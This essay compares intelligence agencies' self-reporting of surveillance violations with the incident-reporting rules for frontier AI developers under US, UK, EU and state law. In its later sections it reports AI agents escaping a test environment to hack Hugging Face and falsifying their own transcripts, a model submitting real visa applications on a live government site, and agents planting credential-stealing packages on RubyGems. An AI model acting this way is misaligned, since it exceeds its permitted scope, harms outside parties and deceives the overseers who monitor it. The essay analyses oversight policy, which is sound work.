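# What Intelligence Agencies' Self-Reporting of Violations Teaches About Incident Disclosure by AI Developers

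## How agencies came to report on themselves in secret

Laws in the United States and Britain limit whose communications intelligence agencies may collect, how long they may keep them and who may read them. An agency that breaks one of these limits must tell an overseer. In the United States the overseer is a court that sits in secret, and in Britain it is a commissioner who is a senior judge. A compliance incident is any breach of the law, court order or internal procedure that governs an agency's surveillance, whether or not it harmed anyone. A self-report is the agency's account of the incident to its overseer.

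The weakness of this arrangement is that the overseer gets most of its facts from the agency it oversees, because people under secret surveillance do not know about it and cannot complain, and outsiders cannot read the files. The overseer can correct little beyond what the agency has noticed, written down and passed on. Regulators of artificial intelligence now face a similar problem with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Intelligence agencies have had this problem for far longer, and their record has become fairly easy to study. The US government had declassified almost nothing from the surveillance court before 2013, but it has since released hundreds of opinions and orders.

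### The American court and what it approves

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after revelations that the government had spied on civil rights activists, anti-war protesters and political opponents. Reggie Walton, the court's presiding judge in 2013, wrote in his *July 29, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* of the Senate Judiciary Committee (Walton, 2013) that eleven federal trial judges take turns on duty in Washington, a week at a time, with a legal staff to help them. Until 2009 the court's offices were in the headquarters of the Justice Department, whose lawyers bring the government's applications. The statute makes the proceedings one-sided. At a hearing, a Justice Department lawyer appears with a witness from the agency that wants the surveillance, and normally nobody appears for the target.

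At first the court ruled on one target at a time, and the government had to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or an agent of one. In *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, Goitein (2026) told the same Senate committee how that changed. She directs the liberty and national security programme at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised secret collection without court orders. Journalists exposed part of it in 2005, and the surveillance court was reluctant to approve it. The government then turned to Congress, which passed a temporary law in 2007 and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008.

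Section 702 lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the US agencies, send the court certifications that name broad categories of intelligence. The four current categories are foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and the international drug trade. The court reviews the certifications and the written procedures that come with them, but it has no part in choosing targets, of whom there were 291,824 in 2024, up from 89,138 in 2013. Self-reports became so important because judges no longer learn about each case, as they do when approving a single wiretap, and have to rely on the government to tell them whether it is following the procedures.

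Collection under Section 702 takes two forms. In "downstream" collection, also known as PRISM, the government gives an American company an identifier such as an email address, and the company hands over messages sent to or from that identifier. In "upstream" collection, equipment searches traffic entering and leaving the country on the internet's main cables for the same kinds of identifiers. Filters are meant to remove purely domestic messages first, but they miss some.

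Foreigners write to Americans, so both methods also collect Americans' communications. Minimisation rules are the court-approved limits on keeping, searching and sharing what the agencies have collected about Americans. *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, a guide that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued before the law's scheduled expiry in April 2026, gives two examples. An analyst who refers to an American in an intelligence report may have to write "named U.S. person #1" instead of the name, and agencies must delete raw material after a set period. A query searches communications already in the database, for instance by an American's name or email address. Queries are the most disputed part of the programme because they let officials find and read Americans' messages without a warrant.

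The court also approved a broader programme, the bulk collection of phone records, which Congress ended in 2015. The National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of most Americans' calls. MPR News' *New NSA revelations stir congressional concern* (2013) reported that these records included the numbers at each end, the time and the duration, but not the conversations. Walton wrote that his staff spent longer on these applications than on ordinary ones, partly because the court had always required the government to also describe in detail how the NSA was carrying out the programme.

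Section 702 expired in June 2026, when Congress failed to renew it. Existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

### The path of one violation

Suppose an NSA analyst searches the content of Section 702 data for an American's email address without first getting the required approval from the agency's lawyers and compliance staff. The analyst or a colleague may notice the mistake, or an auditor may find it later in the logs. Staff must report any mistake they see or suspect, and the agency forbids reprisals against them for doing so. John DeLong, then the NSA's director of compliance, described this stage and the next ones to reporters in August 2013 (transcript in NSA, *Press Briefing*, 2013).

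The compliance office deals with the incident first. It can bar any use of the search results and send the analyst back for training. The agency has also revoked access to databases after repeated mistakes. Staff then enter the incident in the NSA's quarterly internal report, which mixes breaches of law with breaches of the agency's own stricter policies. DeLong said the policy breaches were included so that staff would catch confusion before anyone broke the law.

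The incident then goes to the inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, and to the general counsel, its chief lawyer. These two offices report outside the agency, using thresholds for a reportable incident that differ from the internal ones. The Defense Department gets quarterly reports, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gets its own, and the Justice Department is told of any incident that falls under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act or an approval by the court. Several overseers had complained that week that they had never seen the NSA's internal report. DeLong answered that they had seen much of the information in it, "just in a different form".

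Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division represent the government before the court and also look for violations themselves. At least every two months, they and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) review each agency that receives raw Section 702 material. ODNI says the Justice Department reviews all targeting decisions and all queries that use an American's identifier. These reviews are the closest the American system comes to an independent check, in which someone the reporting organisation does not direct examines the underlying records. They are a better check on the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, than on the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department and so answers to the same Attorney General as the lawyers who review it.

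Rule 13(a) of the court's rules of procedure also requires the government to file a written notice with the court "immediately" on discovering that someone has carried out a court-approved activity in a way that broke the court's terms or the law. The notice must give the facts, any changes the government has made or proposes to make, and its plans for the information it should not have obtained. Because "immediately" leaves little time for inquiry, the first notice is usually preliminary. The court's legal staff read it and bring significant matters to a judge, who may seek more information by telephone, in a meeting or at a hearing. A final notice normally follows once the facts are known and the agency has destroyed any information it collected without authorisation. Walton wrote that judges sometimes order particular corrective steps and, less often, order the government to stop the activity.

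Congress learns of the same incident through periodic reports. According to the intelligence director, even a query that broke the rules because of a typing error is reported to both Congress and the court.

The compliance office, the inspector general, the general counsel and the Justice Department, all part of the executive branch, may all have handled the account of a violation before a judge reads it. By then, several people have had a chance to catch errors in it and have had to decide what to leave out.

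### Inspectors and a tribunal in Britain

Britain divides the work between two bodies. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 created the first, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge. The Commissioner and fellow judges review most surveillance warrants after a minister has approved them, and a warrant normally takes effect only if a judge also approves it. The Commissioner's inspectors visit the intelligence agencies, police forces and other public bodies that use these powers. They read applications and records and question the staff who do the work. Officials must by law give them the documents, information and technical help they ask for.

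The Commissioner has inspectors, which the American court does not, but they visit only periodically and read only a sample. Between visits, the Commissioner depends on the agencies, which must report their own errors. The Commissioner must tell the person affected about any error that the Commissioner considers serious and in the public interest to disclose.

The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which dates from 2000, hears complaints from anyone who believes that a public body has unlawfully spied on them. They can bring a complaint without proof. The tribunal can demand documents from the agency, quash a warrant, order the destruction of records and award compensation. It can also hear the agency's evidence in a closed session without the complainant. Someone who loses usually learns only that the tribunal has made no determination in their favour, which could mean that the surveillance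 was lawful or that there was none. The tribunal lets people who have been wronged seek a remedy themselves, which the American court mostly does not, but it helps only those who already suspect surveillance, and it must rely heavily on what the agency finds in its own files.

### What the surveillance court can check

In the summer of 2013, American officials cited the surveillance court as a safeguard. President Obama told a news conference that its judges were "empowered to look over our shoulder". *The Washington Post* then obtained internal NSA records, leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, that showed thousands of violations a year. In a written response to the newspaper's questions, Walton said that the court is "forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information" it receives and "does not have the capacity to investigate issues of noncompliance". The *Post*'s article on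 his statement, *Court* (Leonnig, 2013), added that without drastic steps the court also could not check the government's assurance that the violations were unintentional.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, read the statement as the court "admitting that it cannot conduct the oversight" that the President and others had said it provided (EFF, 2013). Civil liberties advocates had long called the court a rubber stamp, and EFF thought this was worse.

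Walton had made a narrower claim, that in enforcing its orders the court is "in the same position as any other court". This is partly right, since ordinary judges do not send out investigators either. But when an ordinary judge orders a company to stop polluting a river, the people downstream can be expected to return to court if the pollution continues. The surveillance court has no such outside party to alert it. Walton also did not claim that the judges were helpless. They can demand more detail, hold hearings and attach reporting conditions to an approval, and judges had asked to visit NSA headquarters to inspect its operations. Leonnig reported that it was unclear how often they pressed for detail on individual violations. The court then had five lawyers to review violation reports, and the government did not typically tell it details such as the names of people whose data an analyst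 had wrongly searched.

Congress partly changed this in 2015, when it provided for outside lawyers, known as amici curiae or friends of the court, to argue before the court in significant cases. They can dispute the government's reading of the law, but they have no staff of auditors. Goitein told the Senate that the court still hears only from the government in too many cases, and that a 2024 law narrowed the issues amici may address.

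### Two readings of one record

Officials and critics largely agree on which violations became known, but they disagree about what it means that the government usually reported them itself.

Officials made their interpretation public in 2013. Robert Litt, general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence, defended the programmes as lawful and closely overseen in a July speech, part of the Brookings Institution's *Privacy, Technology and National Security* (2013). In August, the Director's office released court documents about Section 702, some of them embarrassing, and presented them as proof of a "strong commitment to detecting, correcting, and reporting mistakes" (ODNI, 2013). On this view, a large operation will make errors, and a working compliance system will produce many reports of them.

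DeLong compared about a hundred query incidents in the leaked report with some 20 million queries a month and got an error rate of 0.0005 per cent, or five in a million. (The report covered a quarter, so if anything he overstated the rate of known errors.) He said that none of the incidents was wilful and that the safeguards were meant to catch a mistake at one stage before it could spread to the next. The NSA also had more than 300 people working on privacy compliance, four times as many as in 2009, according to a statement in WORLD's *Surveillance rules more like surveillance suggestions*. Self-reports have also had consequences. Partly because of incidents it had reported to the court, the NSA deleted three years of call records from the smaller programme that replaced bulk collection, and it suspended that programme in early 2019, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

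DeLong's figure is weak because its hundred errors are only the ones the NSA found. Marcy Wheeler, a journalist who has followed the court's opinions closely, observed in emptywheel's *Both These Things Cannot Be True* that the agency discovered some of the most sensitive violations mainly through audits, so the total depended partly on how many people were auditing. It was also unclear how freely the agency spoke to its overseers. The Los Angeles Times' *National Security Agency broke privacy rules, documents show* (2013) quoted an instruction to analysts not to give overseers "any extraneous information". DeLong replied that this guidance concerned one-sentence summaries of why the NSA had chosen a target, not incident reports, and that the Justice Department still received the full details of why the agency believed the target to be a foreigner abroad. If so, the quotation makes the instruction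 sound worse than it was.

Wheeler's 2017 article, *The NSA's 12-Year Struggle to Follow the Law*, sets out the critics' case by listing three ways violations come to light. Defendants who face evidence from this surveillance can ask a court to examine how the government got it, but by her account this has almost never exposed anything. Whistleblowers come forward very rarely. That leaves the agencies' own reports, so the NSA "effectively, gets to police itself". Judges have complained about those reports. Thomas Hogan was surprised to learn that the NSA had been reporting only systematic violations and specific misrepresentations, and Rosemary Collyer wrote in 2017 that "too often" the government failed to notify the court promptly.

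In October 2018 the FISA Court ruled that the FBI's procedures for searching Americans' communications violated both the statute and the Constitution. When the ruling became public a year later, Goitein argued in Just Security's *The FISA Court's 702 Opinions, Part I* that the system had not worked. She acknowledged that Justice Department audits had caught the violations, the department had reported them, the court had heard from amici and ordered remedies, and a 2015 law had forced publication. But the ruling was the fourth major opinion in ten years to document substantial violations of the rules that protect Americans' privacy under Section 702. The remedy was more record-keeping, and the government had held the ruling back for a year while it appealed.

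Newer evidence has not settled the matter. Goitein acknowledged in January 2026 that court opinions and a report by the Justice Department's inspector general suggest that the FBI's rate of violations has fallen since 2024, although the inspector general thought it was much too soon to say the problem was over. She was more concerned about searches that nobody had counted. In 2024 the National Security Division discovered that FBI staff were querying Section 702 data through an "advanced filter function" without the legally required approvals, and that nobody was tracking or auditing the results. The FBI stopped using the tool, but in March 2026 the court reportedly found that it was using a similar one (Brennan Center for Justice, 2026).

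Both sides can cite the 2024 episode as evidence. Government lawyers found the problem, as the officials' reading would predict, but the reassuring figures for that period had left out an unknown number of searches, as the critics would expect. The self-reports show that agencies find many of their own errors and disclose some that embarrass them. Much of Goitein and Wheeler's own evidence comes from opinions that judges wrote after the government had admitted a problem. But the reports don't show what share of violations the agencies find. The number of reported violations may rise because there are more violations or more auditors, and it may fall because conduct has improved or because a search tool leaves no trace in the audit. Someone outside the agency has to examine the underlying records to determine which explanation is right.

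### The position of AI developers

Frontier developers hold the same kind of advantage over anyone who would oversee them. The logs of what an AI agent did sit on the company's servers or its customers'. Outsiders can examine an unreleased model only if the developer lets them, and they see internal safety test results when the company publishes them or a law compels it to. Much like the NSA, the developer also decides how many people read the logs and what they look for. A regulator trying to reconstruct the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to start with the companies' records. It would also have had less power than Walton, because the surveillance court approves an agency's procedures every year and can withhold approval, while no American judge has to approve a frontier model before a company trains it.

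## What counts as a reportable violation

An organisation that holds the only full record of an event also has to decide whether the law requires it to report that event. It applies a reporting trigger, which defines the events it must report. Some triggers depend on a broken rule and some on harm. Others extend to near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one.

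If the trigger is a broken rule, the agency has to report the analyst's unapproved search for an American's email address even if it returned nothing. Under a harm trigger, the agency reports the search only if it hurt someone, for example by sending police to the wrong house. A near-miss trigger would also cover a search that the software blocked at the last moment.

Surveillance law decides what must be reported mainly by whether a rule was broken, while the American state laws on frontier AI look mainly at harm. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in 2026, California said the event fell below its law's reporting threshold.

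### Surveillance law starts from broken rules

Rule 13 of the surveillance court's rules of procedure requires the government to correct the record in writing if it discovers that a submission misstated or omitted a material fact. The government must also notify the court of violations, which include any approved activity that "did not comply with the Court's authorization or approval or with applicable law".

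The government must report any non-compliance, however small and whether or not it caused harm. A single improper query counts, and so does a system that has collected the wrong messages for years. But the rule covers only activity the court has approved, which excludes much of the NSA's spying abroad, conducted under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order from 1981. The rule also covers only violations the government discovers, so an agency that does not look for them will have none to report. And the NSA has at times used its own, narrower criteria for what to report, as Judge Hogan discovered.

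Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, public authorities must report every "relevant error" they know of to the Commissioner, whether or not it caused harm. Section 231 defines a relevant error as one an authority makes in complying with a legal requirement that the Commissioner's judges review, provided that a statutory code of practice identifies that kind of error. A relevant error becomes a "serious error" only if the Commissioner considers that it caused "significant prejudice or harm to the person concerned", and a breach of that person's human rights is not enough by itself.

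Britain's harm test determines only whether the Commissioner must consider telling the victim. The Commissioner applies it after the authority has reported, so an agency cannot keep an error from its overseer by deciding that the error was harmless. The list of error types is the weak point, because it appears in codes that ministers draft. The Act partly compensates by requiring the Commissioner to keep the definition of a relevant error under review.

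### What the NSA counted in 2012

The definition also determines what a published total means. The best-known total comes from an internal NSA audit of May 2012, which Snowden leaked and Barton Gellman described in *The Washington Post* in August 2013. The agency had recorded 2,776 incidents in the year to the end of March 2012, of which 719 fell under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The other 2,057 fell under Executive Order 12333, so Rule 13 did not apply to about three-quarters of the total.

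Many of the incidents involved "roamers", foreigners whose mobile phones the NSA was lawfully monitoring abroad and who then flew to the United States. The surveillance broke the rules from then until the agency noticed and stopped, though the analyst may have done nothing wrong. The quarterly total rose from 546 to 865 over the year, and the NSA thought that visits for the Chinese New Year might explain part of the rise. A reader who saw only the totals could have concluded that the agency was becoming more careless.

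The audit covered only the NSA's headquarters and other sites in the Washington area, and officials told Gellman that the number would be substantially higher if it included other units and regional centres. It also did not cover "incidental" collection, in which the NSA picks up an American's messages while lawfully targeting a foreigner. The agency's rules do not treat that as a violation, although for many Americans it is the main way their messages reach the government.

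The incidents also varied greatly in size. In February 2012 the NSA found that it had kept 3,032 files of call records that the surveillance court had ordered it to destroy. It counted this as one incident, though an analyst's typing error could also count as one.

Nobody can turn 2,776 into an error rate, because the incidents do not share a denominator. DeLong could divide query errors by queries, but roamers would have to be divided by the number of phones under surveillance, and wrongly kept files by the number of files in storage. Even with the right denominators, any rate would, like DeLong's, cover only errors detected at some of the agency's sites.

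Totals of AI incidents also depend on what counts as one incident. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, published by the Governor of California in November 2026, refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. One of the best-known incidents involved about 1,200 AI agents, and another consisted of twenty submissions to a government website over several months. Either could count as one incident or as many, so a yearly total would mean little until a regulator had chosen a unit.

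### How AI laws define an incident

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if an AI system's malfunction or other failure leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these outcomes:

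- someone's death, or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The clause on fundamental rights applies when a rule is broken, while the other clauses require harm. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined and that industry had criticised the resulting confusion.

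The definition fits frontier models badly. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a specific purpose, and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" among serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, similarly commits developers to report such breaches if their model's involvement led to them directly or indirectly. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission alone enforces these rules and says it will follow its own guidelines.

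California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires frontier developers to report each "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives that term four meanings:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
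- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to elicit such behaviour, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

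The theft of a model's weights, even by a foreign government, is therefore reportable only if someone is hurt. The same is true when a model escapes its developer's control. Legislators chose this result by amending the bill to reduce certain categories of incident, in the words of a California State Assembly analysis, "to those that actually result in harm".

Deception is the only reportable category that does not require harm, but the developer has to judge whether the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI argues that no developer can make that judgement with confidence. A company that would rather not report could easily decide that the risk is not materially higher, and might do so in good faith.

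SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but a breach of the framework is not in itself a critical safety incident. In this respect the law is weaker than Rule 13, which requires the government to report breaches of the approved procedures.

New York and Illinois have copied California's four categories almost word for word. New York's governor signed amendments to the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and the law applies from 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both keep the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The Illinois act was signed on 6 July 2026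 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, though many of its duties start only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The three states differ mainly on what a developer must know when the reporting period begins. In California, the period begins when the developer discovers an incident. In New York and Illinois, the developer only needs to have learned facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. This lower threshold makes it harder for a company to delay reporting by leaving its investigation open, but it does not make any additional events reportable.

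Federal guidance issued in October 2026 takes a different approach. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, by the national standards institute (NIST), the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), defines a control incident as one or more AI agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. The definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The NSA therefore helped write the definition closest to the one it must follow itself. Actions that an outsider tricked the agent into taking do not count, because the agencies treat them as instructed.

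The guidance separately defines a near-miss, in the sense given above, and recommends that developers set criteria for detecting both. The existing federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, quoted in a footnote, is similarly broad and includes a violation, or an imminent threat of violation, of security policies. But the law does not require companies to follow the guidance.

### Two hard cases

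In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the Institute for Law & AI, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and some falsified their own transcripts. Nobody is known to have been hurt.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the other, less dramatic case, in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model used the real form on a live State Department website, submitting 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

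The table applies each definition to both cases. For the surveillance rules, it treats the developer's limits on the test as if they had the force of a court order or statute.

| Definition | Hugging Face intrusion | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance court, Rule 13 (by analogy) | Yes: the agents broke the limits on the test | Yes, for the same reason |
| Britain, relevant error (by analogy) | Yes, if a code listed this kind of error | Yes, on the same condition |
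| Britain, serious error (by analogy) | Arguable: an outside company suffered harm | No: no significant harm to anyone |
| California, SB 53 | No, according to the state | Almost certainly not: no injury and no known deception of the developer |
| New York, from January 2027 | No, if the regulator reads the words as California does | Almost certainly not |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | No, on the same reading | Almost certainly not |
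| EU AI Act, read literally | Probably not: no physical damage | No |
| EU guidelines and Code of Practice | Probably yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably not: no breach of the department's systems |
| US federal guidance, control incident | Yes, but reporting is voluntary | Probably yes, if the actions were "significant"; also voluntary |

Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, according to the state, the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the threshold. The statute's wording can support that position but does not require it. The harm categories clearly do not apply, because there was no known injury and no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. The deception category comes closer to applying, because agents that falsify transcripts may well be subverting their developer's monitoring, and the test was meant to measure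 hacking ability, not to elicit deception. Whether it applies would then depend on whether the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and reasonable people could disagree about that. It is also unclear from public information whether the internal model chiefly responsible had enough training compute to qualify as a frontier model.

The answer under the EU's AI Act is no more certain. Harm to property, read literally, appears to mean damage to physical objects, which the intrusion did not cause. The intrusion probably does count under the Commission's guidelines, although they could be read as covering only attacks on a model, not attacks by one. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the internal model that led the intrusion. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, brought the incident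 within the Act, because OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July while the incident was under way.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. But it did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The institute suggests legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. If so, the duty to report depends heavily on how cautious a company's lawyers are.

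Both companies disclosed the events in the table, so neither case shows what a reluctant company would have done. US law would not have required disclosure. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad US duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Some laws cover particular consequences, such as a leak of personal data or a cyber incident that matters to a listed company's investors. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, then appointed an official to design the disclosure process.

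The visa applications also show a weakness in the federal definition. Hoefer thinks they look very much like a control incident, and they probably were one, since a model told to work in a practice environment acted on a live government service. But the definition also requires the actions to be significant. A company could say that twenty incomplete forms, none of them processed, were trivial. It might be right about the consequences and still be withholding evidence that its model does not stay within a test environment. Requiring a report whenever a rule is broken loses much of its advantage if the reporting organisation decides which breaches are significant.

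### Proposals to widen the definitions

California is reconsidering its reporting threshold. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reported in September that Governor Gavin Newsom had told state agencies to develop AI safety rules. Executive Order N-9-26 calls for an updated definition of a critical safety incident that would cover losses of control like the one at Hugging Face. The state's November recommendations included broader incident reporting.

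None of this had become law by the start of December. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, reported that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that Newsom planned another order to help agencies prepare for them. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised "full incident reporting". SB 53 provides for an annual review of its definitions of frontier models and their developers, starting by January 2027, but not of its definition of a critical safety incident. A reviewer could therefore update who must report each year without reconsidering which incidents count.

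The most detailed proposal, from the Institute for Law & AI, would make certain events reportable whether or not they cause harm, including the theft of an unreleased model's weights, an autonomous cyberattack and a model's circumvention of its developer's controls. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training, so that a dangerous model would not fall outside the law because it used less computing power. The Office of Emergency Services could also add categories by regulation.

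The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act of 2026, that would create federal reporting of critical safety incidents and restrict state AI laws for three years. A federal law might not quickly settle what counts as a reportable incident. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

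### Whether broad triggers would flood the overseer

Requiring a report whenever a rule is broken, rather than only when harm results, has a practical advantage. A developer can usually establish that a model left its test environment, but it may never establish what harm followed, especially if the people affected do not know that a model was involved. Surveillance targets rarely find out they were watched, so if intelligence agencies had to report only harmful violations, they would file few reports however many violations there were. Harm also depends on luck. A model that files incomplete visa forms may have failed in the same way as one that disrupts a hospital, and a regulator would learn more by hearing about the forms first.

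Industry's main objection is the volume of reports. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that overly broad definitions would produce so many reports that serious ones would be hidden, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report inconsistently. Its members would have to write the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow duty, but the problem of volume is real. Roamers made up a large part of the NSA's total and probably taught an overseer little about the agency's conduct.

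The 2012 audit counted 719 NSA incidents under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. If the agency had sent the surveillance court a separate notice for each, the court's five lawyers would have had about 14 a week to read between them. That would have been a substantial load, particularly since the FBI and other agencies also report, but not an impossible one, and many notices would have concerned the same few causes. AI developers could produce far more reports. One company may run thousands of agents at once, and if it had to submit a separate report each time an agent opened a file outside its instructions, a small state office could not read them all.

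A regulator can reduce the reporting load without losing information by letting one report cover many similar events, as the NSA's quarterly reports do. It can also set up two-tier reporting, in which the organisation reports serious breaches promptly to the overseer and handles minor ones and near-misses more simply. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, counts the sorting of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

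Supporters of two tiers disagree about whether the lower tier should be compulsory. The Frontier Model Forum would reserve formal reports for events above a clear threshold and leave near-misses to voluntary sharing, because companies may share less if sharing exposes them to further duties. The Institute for Law & AI would require developers to report near-misses too, along with any other event they consider important to public safety, public health or national security. Hoefer explains that near-miss reports are worth having because a collection of them, unlike a single accident, can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly.

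Britain uses a compromise that differs somewhat from both proposals. Its code of practice on communications data, the records of who contacted whom and when, separates "reportable" from "recordable" errors. If an authority wrongly obtains someone's data, it must report the error to the Commissioner. If it catches the mistake before obtaining any data, it need only keep a record, which the Commissioner's inspectors can read when they visit. The Commissioner avoids a stream of minor notices but can still check whether the authority has misclassified a serious error as recordable.

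A voluntary lower tier lacks that check, and an NSA error from 2008 suggests why it matters. The agency intercepted a large number of calls from Washington because a programming error confused 202, the city's area code, with 20, the international code for Egypt. Gellman reported that the NSA described the error in a "quality assurance" review and did not send the review to its oversight staff. The agency had noticed and recorded the error, but the people responsible for reporting violations never received it because it had been classed as a matter of quality.

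## Who finds the violations

Before an agency can decide whether it must report a violation, someone has to notice it. The person responsible may admit it, the organisation's monitoring may detect it, an outside auditor may find it in the records, or a victim or journalist may uncover it.

Agencies seldom publish how they discovered each violation, so it is usually hard to tell which of these four routes uncovers the most. The best exception is the FBI's queries of Section 702 data. Justice Department auditors have reviewed these queries for years, and for one recent year a published count separates the violations that auditors found from those that FBI offices reported themselves.

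### The scale of the FBI's improper queries

FBI staff may normally query Section 702 data only to find foreign intelligence. They need specific facts suggesting that the query will find some, and they must word it to avoid returning much else. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division check queries against this standard. The department's Office of the Inspector General traced the history of these checks in *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025).

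For several years after Congress created Section 702 in 2008, the lawyers found no significant problems, but around 2016 they began to find many more violations. Some FBI staff had fundamentally misunderstood the standard. A batch job, which runs many search terms under a single justification, could also turn one mistake into thousands of violations. Anchorage Daily News' *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (2023) described an analyst who ran a batch job on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, on the grounds that the campaign was a target of foreign influence. Other improper queries searched for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and members of Congress.

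The surveillance court learned how large the problem was in stages. Its October 2018 ruling referred to "a large number of unjustified queries" about Americans. In November 2020 it wrote that the FBI's failure to apply the standard was "more pervasive than was previously believed", and in September 2021 it called the problems "substantial and persistent". The best-known figure, more than 278,000 non-compliant queries, comes from its April 2022 opinion, as quoted in Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*.

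The 278,000 figure covers "raw FISA-acquired information", meaning unfiltered material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act as a whole, so some of the queries may not have involved Section 702 data. News reports have given different periods for the count, so it can't be used as an annual rate. There were probably also far fewer than 278,000 bad decisions, since one decision about campaign donors could produce 19,000 queries.

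The violation rate among queries that the Justice Department reviewed then fell from about 9.4 per cent in 2021 to 3.1 per cent in 2022 and less than 1 per cent in the year after April 2024. By then the FBI had redesigned its search system and required a lawyer's approval for every batch job.

### How few the FBI reported itself

The court had noticed early on that it rarely heard about violations from the people who committed them. emptywheel's *The Latest Stinky 702 Opinion Bodes Poorly for the Next One* (2020) quoted an opinion about searches for evidence of crimes unrelated to foreign intelligence, in which the judge wrote that the government had reported violations late, "usually after they were uncovered during oversight reviews".

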